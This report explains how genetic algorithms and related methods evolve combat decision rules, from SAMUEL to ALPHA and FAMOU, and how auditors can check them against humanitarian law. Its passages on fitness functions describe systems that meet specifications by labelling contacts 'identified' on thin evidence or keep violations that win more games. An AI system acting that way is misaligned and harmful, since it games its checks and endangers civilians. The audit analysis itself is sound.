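# Evolving decision rules for weapons, and checking them against legal and ethical limits

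## What is an evolved weapon decision rule, and what limits is it meant to obey?

A weapon decision rule specifies what action a combat system takes under a given condition. For example, a rule may specify that the system holds fire if it has not identified a contact (an object its sensors have detected). A working system needs many such rules, covering when to manoeuvre, wait and fire, and together they form its rule set. Engineers can write a rule set by hand or search for one with a genetic algorithm, which tests many candidate rule sets in simulated combat and makes new candidates from those that score best. Rules produced this way are called evolved rules.

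The hold-fire rule has real counterparts. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes American weapons whose software compares a potential target with a stored library of approved targets. If there is no match, the weapon does not attack. Such a rule depends on correct identification. If the software wrongly labels an airliner as a military aircraft, the contact is no longer "unidentified" and the rule does not apply. Misidentification is common. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that it caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted. Human operators made most of those mistakes, which CNAS sees as a reason for better machine identification, but they are also a reason to check what a rule's condition measures.

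Evolved rule sets sit between scripted weapons and learned controllers. CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979, was a scripted weapon whose designers decided in advance that it would ignore surface ships and respond only to submarines. A learned controller is typically a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights adjusted by training, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single weight. An evolved rule set resembles a script because it consists of conditions and actions that a person can in principle read, but no person chose them.

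The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees a continuum between simple rules and artificial intelligence. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, retells his example of a thermostat with two rules, one for too hot and one for too cold. Does it become artificial intelligence at 17 rules, or at 20? Readability is probably a continuum too. Anyone can follow two rules, but a few hundred that interact may be impossible for anyone to follow, whoever or whatever wrote them.

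### How the search works

A genetic algorithm borrows its outline from natural selection. It has five parts.

1. Population. The program creates a batch of candidate rule sets, often at random. It stores each one as a string of values, so that a given position might hold the action for "contact unidentified".
2. Scoring. A simulator, which is a program that models the combat system, its surroundings and the other parties, runs every rule set through a number of episodes. A formula called the fitness function turns the outcomes into one number per rule set.
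3. Selection. The program picks parents, favouring high scores. In one common scheme the chance of being picked is proportional to the score, so four candidates with scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2 have chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Weak candidates keep a small chance, which preserves variety.
4. Recombination. The program splices two parents together. A child might take the first half of its string from one and the second half from the other.
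5. Mutation. The program changes a few positions at random, which lets in actions that neither parent had.

The children then replace some or all of the old population, and scoring starts again. The loop ends after a fixed number of generations or when scores stop rising. The search returns the best candidate it tried, which is not guaranteed to be the best possible one.

In its simplest form the fitness of a rule set r is an average over N episodes:

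F(r) = [s(r, e₁) + s(r, e₂) + … + s(r, e_N)] / N

Here s(r, e) is the score that r earns in episode e. The designers' preferences can affect the search only through s, the choice of episodes, or restrictions on which candidates the program will accept. Suppose s is 1 for a won episode and 0 for a lost one. A rule set that holds fire on unidentified contacts wins 30 episodes out of 50 and scores 0.60. Another fires on them, wins 33 and scores 0.66. Selection favours the second rule set because the formula includes no penalty for firing on unidentified contacts.

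An engineer who writes a rule by hand can explain its purpose, and a reviewer can check the rule against that purpose. For an evolved rule, the reviewer knows only that rule sets containing it scored well. The rule may have helped, or it may only have been in the same set as another rule that did. It may also cover a situation that never came up in any episode, in which case the search produced no evidence about it. A reviewer who finds an odd rule cannot tell at a glance which explanation is right.

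Reinforcement learning, the more familiar way to train a controller in a simulator, also works from a score, called reward. In its gradient-based form, the program uses many episodes to estimate how a small change in each weight would alter the expected reward J, then moves all the weights θ a short step in the direction that increases J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the length of the step. This requires the controller's behaviour to change smoothly as the weights change. With sharp if-then rules, a small shift in a threshold usually has no effect until it reaches a point where the behaviour changes abruptly. A genetic algorithm needs only the score, not its gradient, so it can search directly over rules, including how many there are and how they connect, though it often needs more simulated episodes. Both methods depend equally on the score and the simulator, and a fault in either one distorts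 the results of both.

The search that evolves a rule set usually runs before anyone deploys the system, and the winning rules then stay fixed. Whether the rules can still change matters legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, is especially worried about weapons whose functioning can change after a person has activated them. A fixed rule set avoids that concern, but its user may still be unable to predict its output. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain as indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful.

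### The limits

The legal limits come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most here, and their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Articles 51 and 52 detail the protections for civilians and civilian objects, respectively.

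Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57(2)(a)(i)).

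Target verification has to come before any weighing of civilian harm because, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at military objectives. Türkiye is not a party to the Protocol, and it said in September 2026 that it accepts duties of this kind only to the extent of its existing obligations, according to a United Nations machine transcript of the session. Sari notes, however, that the duty to verify targets is also a rule of customary law, which does not depend on signing the treaty.

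Rules of engagement are a different kind of limit, set by a military authority to direct when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, and they can change from one mission to the next. A rule set that evolved under one mission's directions may therefore break the next mission's, even if the rule set stays the same.

Saying that a rule set "obeys" the law is shorthand for saying that the people who field it can meet their own legal duties while using it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

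Lawyers disagree about what that takes. The ICRC holds that when commanders activate a weapon, they must assess the lawfulness of every strike it could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, including under foreseeable changes in circumstances. Sari replies that the duty is to verify the actual person or object under attack. A commander who has chosen only a category of targets does not yet know which person or object that will be, and so cannot fully meet the duty at activation. On the ICRC's view, an audit has to show that the rule set is predictable enough for the commander to judge in advance. If Sari is right, part of the factual work of verification happens after activation, while the rules are running, and an audit has to assess how well the rules do it.

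### Which systems count as autonomous weapons

Definitions of an autonomous weapon usually describe a system that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both use versions of this definition but classify some weapons differently. One American munition releases submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition then selects a vehicle to attack. According to CNAS, the Department counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. The ICRC, by contrast, lists sensor-fused munitions, along with landmines, among the weapons that fit its definition of autonomous.

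The Group of Governmental Experts has revised its characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems several times. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an argument over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage"; by December 2025 the draft included it. In September 2026 the Group agreed on new wording that describes weapons and technical components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with deadly effect and without intervention by a human operator. The chair called this a working characterization and stressed that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects that, read literally, "capable" covers sensors and other parts of a network merely because they might contribute to an attack.

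A treaty will not settle the matter soon. In November 2026 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Group works, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

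All of these definitions depend on what the rules control, not on how the rules were produced. The ICRC states that autonomy in navigation alone does not make a weapon system autonomous, so its definition excludes an evolved rule set that only steers. The definition does cover a rule set that determines when to fire and at what target without human intervention, even if it contains no machine learning in the modern sense.

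### Three questions for an auditor

Suppose an auditor receives an evolved rule set, the simulator that produced it and a specification, meaning a limit written precisely enough for a program to check. For the hold-fire rule the specification might read: the system never fires at a contact whose status is "unidentified". The auditor can ask:

- Does the system meet the written specification?
- Does the specification express the legal or ethical limit behind it?
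- Does the simulator resemble the world in which people will use the system?

In engineering, verification checks that a decision rule meets its specification. Validation checks that a specification or model suits its purpose, so it covers both whether the specification matches the limit and whether the simulator matches the world. (Target verification under Article 57 is different, since it is a person's duty to check what is about to be attacked.) The engineering checks are independent of one another, but passing one is easily mistaken for passing them all.

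Checking whether the system meets its specification is the most technical of these tasks and the easiest to automate. A program can replay thousands of episodes and calculate the share in which the system fired at an unidentified contact. For some controllers, a mathematical proof can cover every input in the model.

Deciding whether the specification expresses the limit takes legal judgement. The hold-fire specification forbids firing at unidentified contacts, but Article 57 also requires feasible efforts to find out what the target is. A system could satisfy the specification by labelling a contact "identified" on thin evidence. More careful drafting would not fully solve this problem. According to the ICRC, the definitions of "military objective" and "combatant" call for judgements of context and value, and they "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". A bridge or a lorry,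 for example, may change from a civilian object to a military objective within a day because of how someone is using it. Lawyers and engineers can turn some limits into checkable conditions much more fully than others.

LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, shows that a system can pass its tests and still not satisfy the people responsible for it. It attacked only targets that matched its approved library, and CNAS reports that its developers tested it successfully. The Department of Defense never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger search areas and longer missions.

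The 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS asks states to test these weapons with realistic simulations, among other methods, but showing that a simulation is realistic takes evidence from outside the computer. This is hard for war, because an adversary has every incentive to create situations that the simulator's designers left out. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous systems are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Omissions can also make a rule set look safer than it is. For example, if the simulator contains no civilians, the tests can't show whether a rule set would attack them.

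## How does a genetic algorithm produce combat decision rules, and what has it produced so far?

By 1990, the US Naval Research Laboratory had a working program, SAMUEL, that evolved rules for a simulated aircraft trying to escape a missile (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990, *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*). SAMUEL is small enough to follow from start to finish, and later systems are easier to understand by comparison with it.

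### SAMUEL's task

The simulated world is flat and contains one plane and one missile. An episode begins when the plane detects the missile and ends when the missile either hits or runs out of speed. At each time step the rule set receives readings from six sensors: the plane's last turn, the time since detection, and the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed. The readings are coarse, with 20 possible values for the time and 12 for the bearing, but there are still over 25 million possible combinations. For each combination, the rule set must select one of nine turning rates for the plane. A table with a separate entry for every combination would be too long to write or search, so each rule has to cover many of them.

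The only feedback is a payoff at the end of the episode, which is 1,000 if the plane escapes and 10t if the missile hits at time t, so a failed episode earns between 10 and 200. Grefenstette and colleagues considered scoring each decision as it happened, but they expected that building a reliable judge of single decisions would take about as much human effort as writing the rules by hand. Scoring only the outcome matters for legal limits because some, such as the duty to verify a target, concern what someone did before an attack with the information then available. A payoff based only on how the episode ended can't distinguish a careful decision from a reckless one that turned out well.

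### How SAMUEL's rules choose an action

Each SAMUEL rule has a set of conditions, which are ranges of sensor values, an action and a number called its strength. One sample rule applies when the clock reads between 4 and 14 and four other sensors are within specified ranges. Its action is a 90-degree turn and its strength is 750.

Unlike an ordinary if-then rule, this one can steer the plane even when some of its conditions are not met. When no rule matches the situation completely, the program uses whichever rules match on the most sensors. A reviewer who reads "between 4 and 14" therefore cannot assume that the rule has no effect at 15.

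When matching rules recommend different turns, the program finds the strongest rule for each turn and ignores the rest, so that many weak rules cannot outweigh a strong one. It then picks a turn at random, with probabilities proportional to those strengths. If the strongest rule for turning left has a strength of 750 and the strongest rule for turning right has 250, the plane has a 75% chance of turning left. The same rule set can therefore produce different actions in identical situations, and replaying an episode once does not show what will happen next time. If a system of this kind controlled a weapon, and a forbidden action had a strength of 10 against 990 for the permitted one, the system would take the forbidden action in about one such decision in a hundred.

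The strengths come from experience. After an episode with payoff r, the program updates its estimate μ of the average payoff for every rule that recommended an action the plane actually took:

μ ← (1 − c)μ + c·r

With c = 0.1, an estimate of 500 rises to 550 after a successful evasion. The experiments used a slower rate, 0.01. The program keeps a similar running estimate of how much the payoff varies. A rule's strength is μ − σ, the estimated payoff minus its standard deviation, so a strong rule has payoffs that are both high and consistent.

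All the rules active in an episode receive the same payoff, whether they helped or not. A pointless turn early in a successful episode earns as much credit as the turn that saved the plane. Averaging over many episodes corrects some of this, since a pointless rule will also be active in failed episodes.

### How SAMUEL evolves a rule set

The search works on 100 rule sets, which Grefenstette and colleagues call plans. Each plan starts with nine rules, one for each possible turn, that apply to any sensor reading. Since all nine start with equal strength, the plane at first flies at random. When one of these general rules is active in an episode that ends in escape, the program adds a narrower copy of it, unless the plan already has the maximum of 32 rules. The copy keeps the same turn, but its conditions cover only about half of each sensor's range, around the reading at that moment. For example,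 a clock reading of 4, on a scale from 0 to 19, becomes the condition "2 to 11".

To score a plan, the program runs it through 20 episodes with random starting conditions and averages the payoffs. It then subtracts a baseline that slowly follows the population's mean payoff minus one standard deviation. Plans that score below the baseline get no offspring, so selection is harsher than in the simple proportional scheme.

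Recombination, or crossover, divides the rules of two parent plans between two child plans without changing the rules themselves. Where possible, it keeps together rules that acted one after another in a successful episode. Mutation changes the contents of a rule and can, for example, shift one end of a range or replace the turn. When the researchers used mutation without crossover, the plans were significantly worse throughout the run. But they also point out that a child plan may behave like neither parent, because whether a rule acts depends on all the other rules in the plan. A reviewer's approval of a rule in one plan therefore does not carry over to another.

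Over 200 generations, SAMUEL scores plans on 100 × 20 × 200 = 400,000 episodes. Each episode lasts at most 20 steps, for a total of at most 8 million decisions. Even if no combination of readings came up twice, the search would cover less than a third of the 25 million possible combinations. Its coverage of realistic situations is probably better, because many combinations never occur in flight. Situations the search misses get whatever action the broad rules happen to produce.

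Twenty episodes per plan is a small sample, but it was enough to guide the search because groups of good rules recur in many plans and so are tested far more often than any single plan. A sample this small often misses rare events, though. If a rule set breaks some limit in 1 episode out of 100, the chance that 20 episodes contain no violation is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If SAMUEL's payoff had included a penalty for breaking such a limit, most evaluations of that rule set would not have applied it.

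SAMUEL found plans that performed well in the conditions it trained on but less well under broader test conditions. It controlled only the plane's turns, so the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover it, but Grefenstette and colleagues listed weapons among the controls they might add later.

### Evolving single rules instead of whole rule sets

SAMUEL's genetic algorithm compares complete rule sets, while the other main approach compares individual rules. In *A Survey of Learning Classifier Systems in Games*, Shafi and Abbass trace both to learning classifier systems, a family of rule-learning programs that the computer scientist John Holland introduced. They call the first approach the Pittsburgh style, in which each member of the population is a full rule set. In the Michigan style, each member is one rule, and the whole population makes up the controller.

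Assigning credit is a much more serious problem in the Michigan style. SAMUEL uses a rule's strength to choose among actions during an episode, but its genetic algorithm selects plans on their overall results. A Michigan-style program selects individual rules, so an error in assigning credit directly affects which rules survive. In many of these systems, a rule's fitness was the payoff it collected, which Shafi and Abbass report let over-general rules spread. A rule with loose conditions acts often and can collect plenty of payoff from the situations that suit it, even if it does harm in others.

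XCS, a later system by Stewart Wilson, instead bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its own payoff. For example, a rule that fires on any contact will have a payoff that swings between high and very low if the score penalizes hits on civilian aircraft. Its predictions will be poor, and XCS will give it a low fitness. If the score treats all hits alike, the same rule will predict its payoff well, so XCS's better method of assigning credit can't make up for a score that doesn't distinguish civilian aircraft from other targets.

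Michigan-style systems usually update their rules during operation, while Pittsburgh-style systems need long batches of trials and suit learning done in advance. The Pittsburgh style would generally be easier to audit because it produces a complete rule set that auditors can freeze and test. A Michigan-style system can also be frozen, but someone has to decide when to stop its learning.

The best-known military use of classifier systems concerned the X-31, an American experimental fighter. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes a project that aimed to discover new manoeuvres for the aircraft by evolving them in simulated one-against-one combat. Fighter test pilots rated the early results favourably. Their one complaint was that the simulated opponent always followed the same strategy. A manoeuvre that defeats one fixed opponent may work against others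 or may only exploit that opponent's strategy, and the simulation could not distinguish between these possibilities.

### When the opponent evolves too

In response to the pilots, Smith and colleagues let both aircraft learn through coevolution, in which two populations evolve at the same time and the program scores each against opponents from the other. *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition* (McDonald and Upton, 2005) gives the usual argument for coevolution in combat simulation, that it may find solutions that still work when the adversary adapts.

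Both aircraft developed interesting strategies, but the results became harder to judge. Smith and colleagues attributed this to the red queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If both sides improve equally, each may keep winning half its fights, as if neither had improved. Rule sets that score 0.5 in generation 10 and generation 500 could therefore be very different.

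The most detailed evidence on how coevolution behaves comes from TEMPO, a budgeting game from the 1960s that has taught resource allocation to more than 20,000 students, many of them through an American defence management institute. Two sides divide yearly budgets among offensive forces, defensive forces and intelligence about each other. *Coevolutionary Optimization of Fuzzy Logic Intelligence for Strategic Decision Support* (Johnson, Melich and colleagues, 2005) describes rule sets evolved to play the game. The rules decide what to buy and don't steer or fire anything, so the study is evidence about the method rather than about weapons.

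The researchers kept two populations, initially of 200 rule sets each. Each rule set played against randomly chosen opponents from the other population, and its fitness depended mainly on how often it won and, to a lesser extent, on its margin of victory. The program subtracted points for each extra rule and input. As the researchers raised this penalty across runs, the number of rules fell from about 30 to about 4. A penalty can evidently have a large effect on the outcome, at least when a program can count what it penalises.

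To measure progress consistently, Johnson and colleagues also matched the best evolved player against a fixed opponent built from a few rules of thumb. These games did not affect fitness. Evolved players that could beat the fixed opponent more than half the time usually appeared within roughly the first hundred generations.

After about two weeks of computing, one run produced a winner with only three rules. It beat most people in their first few games. An economist who had played the paper version of TEMPO before narrowly won after a long effort. During the game he attributed sophisticated motives to the machine, and he was dismayed to learn later that it had only three rules. His mistake shows the risk of judging a rule set by its behaviour alone. The written rules could also mislead, because two of the three had the same readable output, "Low", even though the numbers behind the label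 were far apart.

Johnson and colleagues report that several people could generally beat the evolved players after some practice. The humans adapted from game to game, while the rules stayed the same. The rules also made little or no use of information about the opponent, and the researchers could not explain why. Freezing a weapon's rules makes them much easier to audit, but an adversary who encounters them repeatedly can study them too.

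Coevolution also does not necessarily produce better strategies over time. TEMPO allows circular relationships in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. One population can find a weakness in the other, force it to change, and then lose its own advantage, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. In the largest run, which lasted more than 17,000 generations, the variety within the two populations fell, rose again and later began to drop. The champion of the final generation may therefore be worse than an earlier one against some opponents. The same process could remove a useful restraint, such as holding fire in doubtful cases, if losing it did not worsen results against current opponents.

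Coevolved opponents are also scored on winning, so they aren't rewarded for creating situations in which the other side breaks a legal limit. Designers could change that by scoring the second population on the errors it exposes. Johnson and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis evolved procedures for sorting 16 numbers. When he coevolved the test cases as well, scoring them by how well they exposed errors, his best procedure went from 65 comparisons to 61. An auditor could similarly evolve scenarios, scoring them on how often they make a rule set break its specification.

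### Genetic fuzzy trees

TEMPO's rules used fuzzy logic, as does ALPHA, the most widely publicised evolved combat controller. In fuzzy logic, a condition can be partly true instead of only true or false, so an object at some distance might count as "far away" to degree 0.7 and "near" to degree 0.3. The rules for far objects and the rules for near objects then both influence the output, weighted by those degrees. This lets the rules use everyday words while behaviour changes gradually with distance.

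A single fuzzy controller with many inputs needs an unmanageable number of rules. With ten inputs, each with three categories such as low, medium and high, a rule for every combination means 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. The total falls to 81 if nine small controllers combine the inputs two at a time and pass their results on until one output remains, because each controller needs only 3 × 3 = 9 rules.

A genetic fuzzy tree is a set of linked controllers of this kind, tuned together by a genetic algorithm. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the method with LETHA, a controller for a squadron of simulated unmanned aircraft. LETHA's missions included ground targets such as airfields, radar stations and barracks, but the designers supplied the targets and the route, and LETHA mainly managed the squadron's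 defences along the way. The missions therefore did not test whether LETHA could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Ernest and colleagues mention collateral damage as a weakness of remote control because, to save bandwidth, an operator's video may show the target but little of its surroundings.

Splitting a decision into parts reduces the number of rules but can lose connections between inputs. ALPHA's developers acknowledge this, though they believe good design can minimise the problem. Legal limits often depend on such connections. For example, if the branch that decides whether to fire receives a summary "threat" score that blends distance with identification, it may be unable to distinguish a contact that is close but unidentified. An auditor of a fuzzy tree should therefore check which information reaches the firing decision as well as the tree's rules.

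### ALPHA's training and its score

*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) presents ALPHA as a simulated enemy for pilots to train against. The company Psibernetix began developing it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. It was "currently a simulation tool", but the longer-term aim was to form mixed teams of manned and unmanned fighters.

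ALPHA used more than 150 inputs in its example mission and controlled the movement and firing of every aircraft in its group. Its tree had separate branches for overall tactics, firing, evasion, awareness of the situation and "defensiveness", a measure from 0 to 100 per cent of how threatened each aircraft was. EVE, a genetic fuzzy tree that creates and tunes other trees, trained ALPHA. It ran the usual evolutionary loop, with each version of ALPHA in a separate copy of the simulator. ALPHA first fought the laboratory's existing controller and later a series of its own earlier versions, which is a step towards coevolution, although the opponents did not evolve during a training run.

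Ernest and Cohen describe the fitness function in words. In outline it has this form:

F = a·(enemy aircraft destroyed) − b·(own missiles that missed) − c·(own aircraft lost) − d·(defensiveness, summed over time)

The last term distinguishes a mission that ALPHA won comfortably from one in which the enemy nearly fired a shot. It led the search towards quick victories with little exposure to danger. The developers said they designed the function "to completely capture the meaning of good behavior".

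The score measures mission success. The description includes no penalty for breaking a rule of engagement or any other legal limit, and the scenario gave ALPHA no opportunity to commit the most serious kind of violation, firing on something other than an enemy. There were no ground targets and no friendly aircraft to escort, and every aircraft outside ALPHA's own group belonged to the enemy. A rule to fire on every contact without identifying it would have lost no points. Ernest and Cohen rely on formal verification, not the score, to guarantee that ALPHA follows safety specifications and doctrine.

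If this fitness function were reused in a simulation with airliners, it could discourage caution. It deducts points for defensiveness for as long as an aircraft is under threat, so a rule set that waited to identify a doubtful contact would keep losing points. One that fired early would score better unless the designers added a penalty large enough to outweigh the difference.

ALPHA's speed makes it more important to check it beforehand. It could process its sensor data and revise the plan for four aircraft about every 6.5 milliseconds on one core of an ordinary processor, which is too fast for a person to review its decisions. ALPHA also adjusted some of its firing and defensive settings during a mission, depending on how the mission was going, and its developers planned to add more learning of this sort. So even the 2016 version was not entirely fixed, and the planned additions come close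 to what worries the ICRC about weapons that change after activation.

### How strong is the evidence for ALPHA?

ALPHA became known for its performance against Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and experienced air battle manager and instructor. Lee easily beat the laboratory's older controller, but he failed to destroy a single aircraft in repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. Design Engineering quotes him as saying that sessions against it left him "tired, drained and mentally exhausted".

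This result against an experienced opponent is striking and shows that the controller was much better than its predecessor, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Ernest and Cohen present their findings as preliminary and leave formal results to later publications. They do not report how many fights Lee flew, and he is the only human opponent whose results they describe.

Lee was also not an independent tester, because he is one of the paper's six authors and worked with Psibernetix on the tactics of the version that beat him. The first generation of ALPHA had often suffered heavy losses against another version of itself, and ALPHA improved after both expert advice and further training. This record doesn't show how much of ALPHA's skill came from evolution and how much came from Lee and other pilots.

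In the example mission, ALPHA had four aircraft against two, but its opponents had longer-range missiles and the support of a radar aircraft. Ernest and Cohen regard ALPHA's extra aircraft as compensation for its weaker equipment, which may be fair, but only tests at other ratios could show how much they mattered. Human players used an in-house interface that gave them what the developers call a "modest, but reasonable" degree of control over two aircraft at once, which is a different job from flying one fighter from its cockpit.

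All of this work was done in simulators. AFSIM, the Air Force's simulation framework, gave ALPHA noisy data and occasional sensor failures, so it was more demanding than SAMUEL's flat world. Ernest still wanted "more realistic aerodynamic and sensor models", according to Design Engineering. Those improvements would not be enough to test the rules against legal limits, because the simulations included no civilians.

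### Evolution as a source of training opponents

ALPHA's role as a training opponent is typical of the field. *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation* (Harrison, Worden and colleagues, 2010), from Lockheed Martin's training division, proposed evolutionary methods because scripted enemies become repetitive. *A Genetic Programming Framework for Novel Behaviour Discovery in Air Combat Scenarios* (Masek, Lam and colleagues, 2018) used genetic programming, a variant in which the candidates are small programs instead of strings of values.

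In this setting, a rule set that breaks the law of armed conflict may make for a realistic enemy. Developers therefore have little reason to build in legal limits, and leaving them out of the fitness function is not negligent. The omission becomes a problem if somebody later uses the rules, or the fitness function that produced them, in a real weapon.

Evolution also depends heavily on a fast simulator. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI used machine learning, including the evolution of neural networks, to produce air combat behaviour for pilot training. Learning suitable behaviour took up to 44 hours of computing, equivalent to 92 days of simulated flight. The experiments exposed flaws in how the simulator handled time, and it could not run fast and still give reliable data. FFI concluded that machine learning needed a simpler and faster simulation. But simplifying a simulator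 to speed up the search removes detail, and a designer focused on combat performance may well remove civilians and other bystanders first.

### Evolutionary search in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often combines evolution with reinforcement learning. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, train a neural network to control two simulated aircraft against two others. Reinforcement learning does most of the work of adjusting the network's weights θ. Every 20 training episodes, an evolutionary stage creates five altered copies of the network and tests each in ten fights. If the best copy beats the current network by a set margin, the program moves the weights part of the way towards it:

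θ ← (1 − τ)θ + τθ_best

Here τ sets the size of the move. The gradient steps improve the network locally, and the altered copies help it get past points where no small change improves it. The program also keeps up to 50 past versions as opponents and selects harder ones as the network improves.

The win rate during training settled at around 90 per cent. A purely evolutionary method in the same comparison learned much more slowly, which helps to explain why researchers now tend to use evolution as a supplement. In a control experiment, a version trained against opponents of fixed difficulty also reached a high win rate, but Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to one particular strategy. This supports the test pilots' old complaint about fixed opponents.

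Evolved rules appeal to auditors mainly because they are readable, and this hybrid loses that advantage. The network does, however, choose from a short list of outputs, which includes launching a missile. The reward combines the result of the fight, a favourable position and the avoidance of threats, but has no term for legal limits. Tests on real aircraft are left for future work.

The other new direction keeps the readable code but replaces random mutation with a language model. General-purpose systems that do this, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, appeared in 2025. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a capture-the-flag contest between two teams of three sea-going vehicles. It is a game of tagging, without weapons, but it involves pursuit, defence and teamwork against an opponent.

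Each candidate in the FAMOU system is a complete Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines. The search begins with four strategies written by people. At each step, a language model rewrites a successful program, using the rules of the game and a report on how the program did against each opponent. The simulator scores the new program, and each new champion joins the pool of opponents. When progress stalls, the system doubles the weight of the opponent the champion does worst against.

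FAMOU's best configuration won 61.7 per cent of its games against opponents it had not met during the search. ShinkaEvolve, with the same language model, won 78 per cent against familiar opponents but only 34 per cent against unfamiliar ones. A strategy from FAMOU came first in the hardware round of a 2026 competition and third in the simulated round, so some evolved code worked outside simulation, at least in this game. The evidence is limited to one game, and the researchers ran each test of the system's separate components only once.

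Quick scores can also be unreliable. In Li and colleagues' results, rankings based on three games per opponent had almost no relationship to rankings based on 20 to 40 games (correlation 0.11). When they removed the longer evaluations, performance fell by about a quarter. Three games per opponent are too few to identify the better player, so they are far too few to estimate how often a player does something rare and forbidden.

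When a language model mutates the code, a reviewer has to look for new mechanisms as well as changed values. SAMUEL's mutation could alter only a range or a turn, but FAMOU's language models added mechanisms that were in none of the four starting programs, including a method that simulates the next second and a half before choosing a heading. The code is still readable, and a language model could presumably add comments explaining it, but the reviewer has to read up to 1,700 lines whose structure may have changed completely since the last version.

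The instructions for each rewrite can also state a limit in plain language. This would probably make violations less common among new candidates, but selection would still depend on the score. If a rewritten program violated the limit and won more games as a result, the search would keep it and build on it unless the evaluation also checked for the violation.

### Is there an evolved rule set in a fielded weapon?

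None of the work described here shows evolved rules controlling a real weapon. SAMUEL, the X-31 project, LETHA, ALPHA and the 2026 hybrid all ran in simulation, and FAMOU's strategies are for a game without weapons.

The closest public cases are test flights of controllers that learned in simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes a missile-evasion system that directly controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research. It addresses essentially the same problem as SAMUEL did 36 years earlier. The system trained on billions of simulated missions, and students from the Air Force Test Pilot School flew it through more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin does not name the training method. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports that the controllers in another demonstration on real aircraft came from deep multi-agent reinforcement learning.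 Neither test is evidence that evolved rules are in service.

Such a weapon could exist despite the lack of public evidence. Armed forces seldom publish the origins of their software. Engineers could also find a good rule through evolution and then write it into an ordinary script by hand, much as the X-31 project looked for manoeuvres that people could learn from. Nothing in the finished weapon would then show where the rule came from, so a reviewer would have to ask for the development records.

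## Which legal and ethical limits can be written so that a program can check them?

None of the combat scores described so far includes a legal limit. To add one, engineers must write it as a specification, and every specification needs an input that the program can obtain. The input may be a measurement, such as a position or a time; a classification that the system can get wrong, such as "military truck"; or a judgement, such as how much civilian harm a military gain would justify.

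| Limit | Possible specification | Input | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden areas | No shot affects a listed area | Positions and a map | Measurement |
| Required authorisation | No shot without a valid approval for that target | Message log and clock | Measurement |
| Protected objects on a list | No shot affects a listed object | Positions and an up-to-date list | Measurement |
| Distinction | No shot unless the target is very probably a military objective | Sensor data and a classifier | Classification, often judgement too |
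| Surrender | No shot at a person who is surrendering or helpless | Sensor data on posture and behaviour | Classification and judgement |
| Proportionality | No shot if expected civilian harm is excessive | Forecasts of harm and advantage, and a way to compare them | Judgement |
| Precautions | Cancel if the target turns out to be civilian; choose the least harmful workable option | Live information and a list of alternatives | Mixed |

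### Areas, approvals and lists

A forbidden area is the easiest limit to specify. For every time t in an episode, the program checks:

fire(t) ⇒ E(t) ∩ F = ∅

Whenever the system fires, the area affected, E, must not overlap the forbidden area, F. The rule covers the whole affected area because a shot aimed outside a hospital's grounds can still damage the hospital, although checking only the aim point would be simpler. The designers also need a margin for errors in the system's estimate of its own position.

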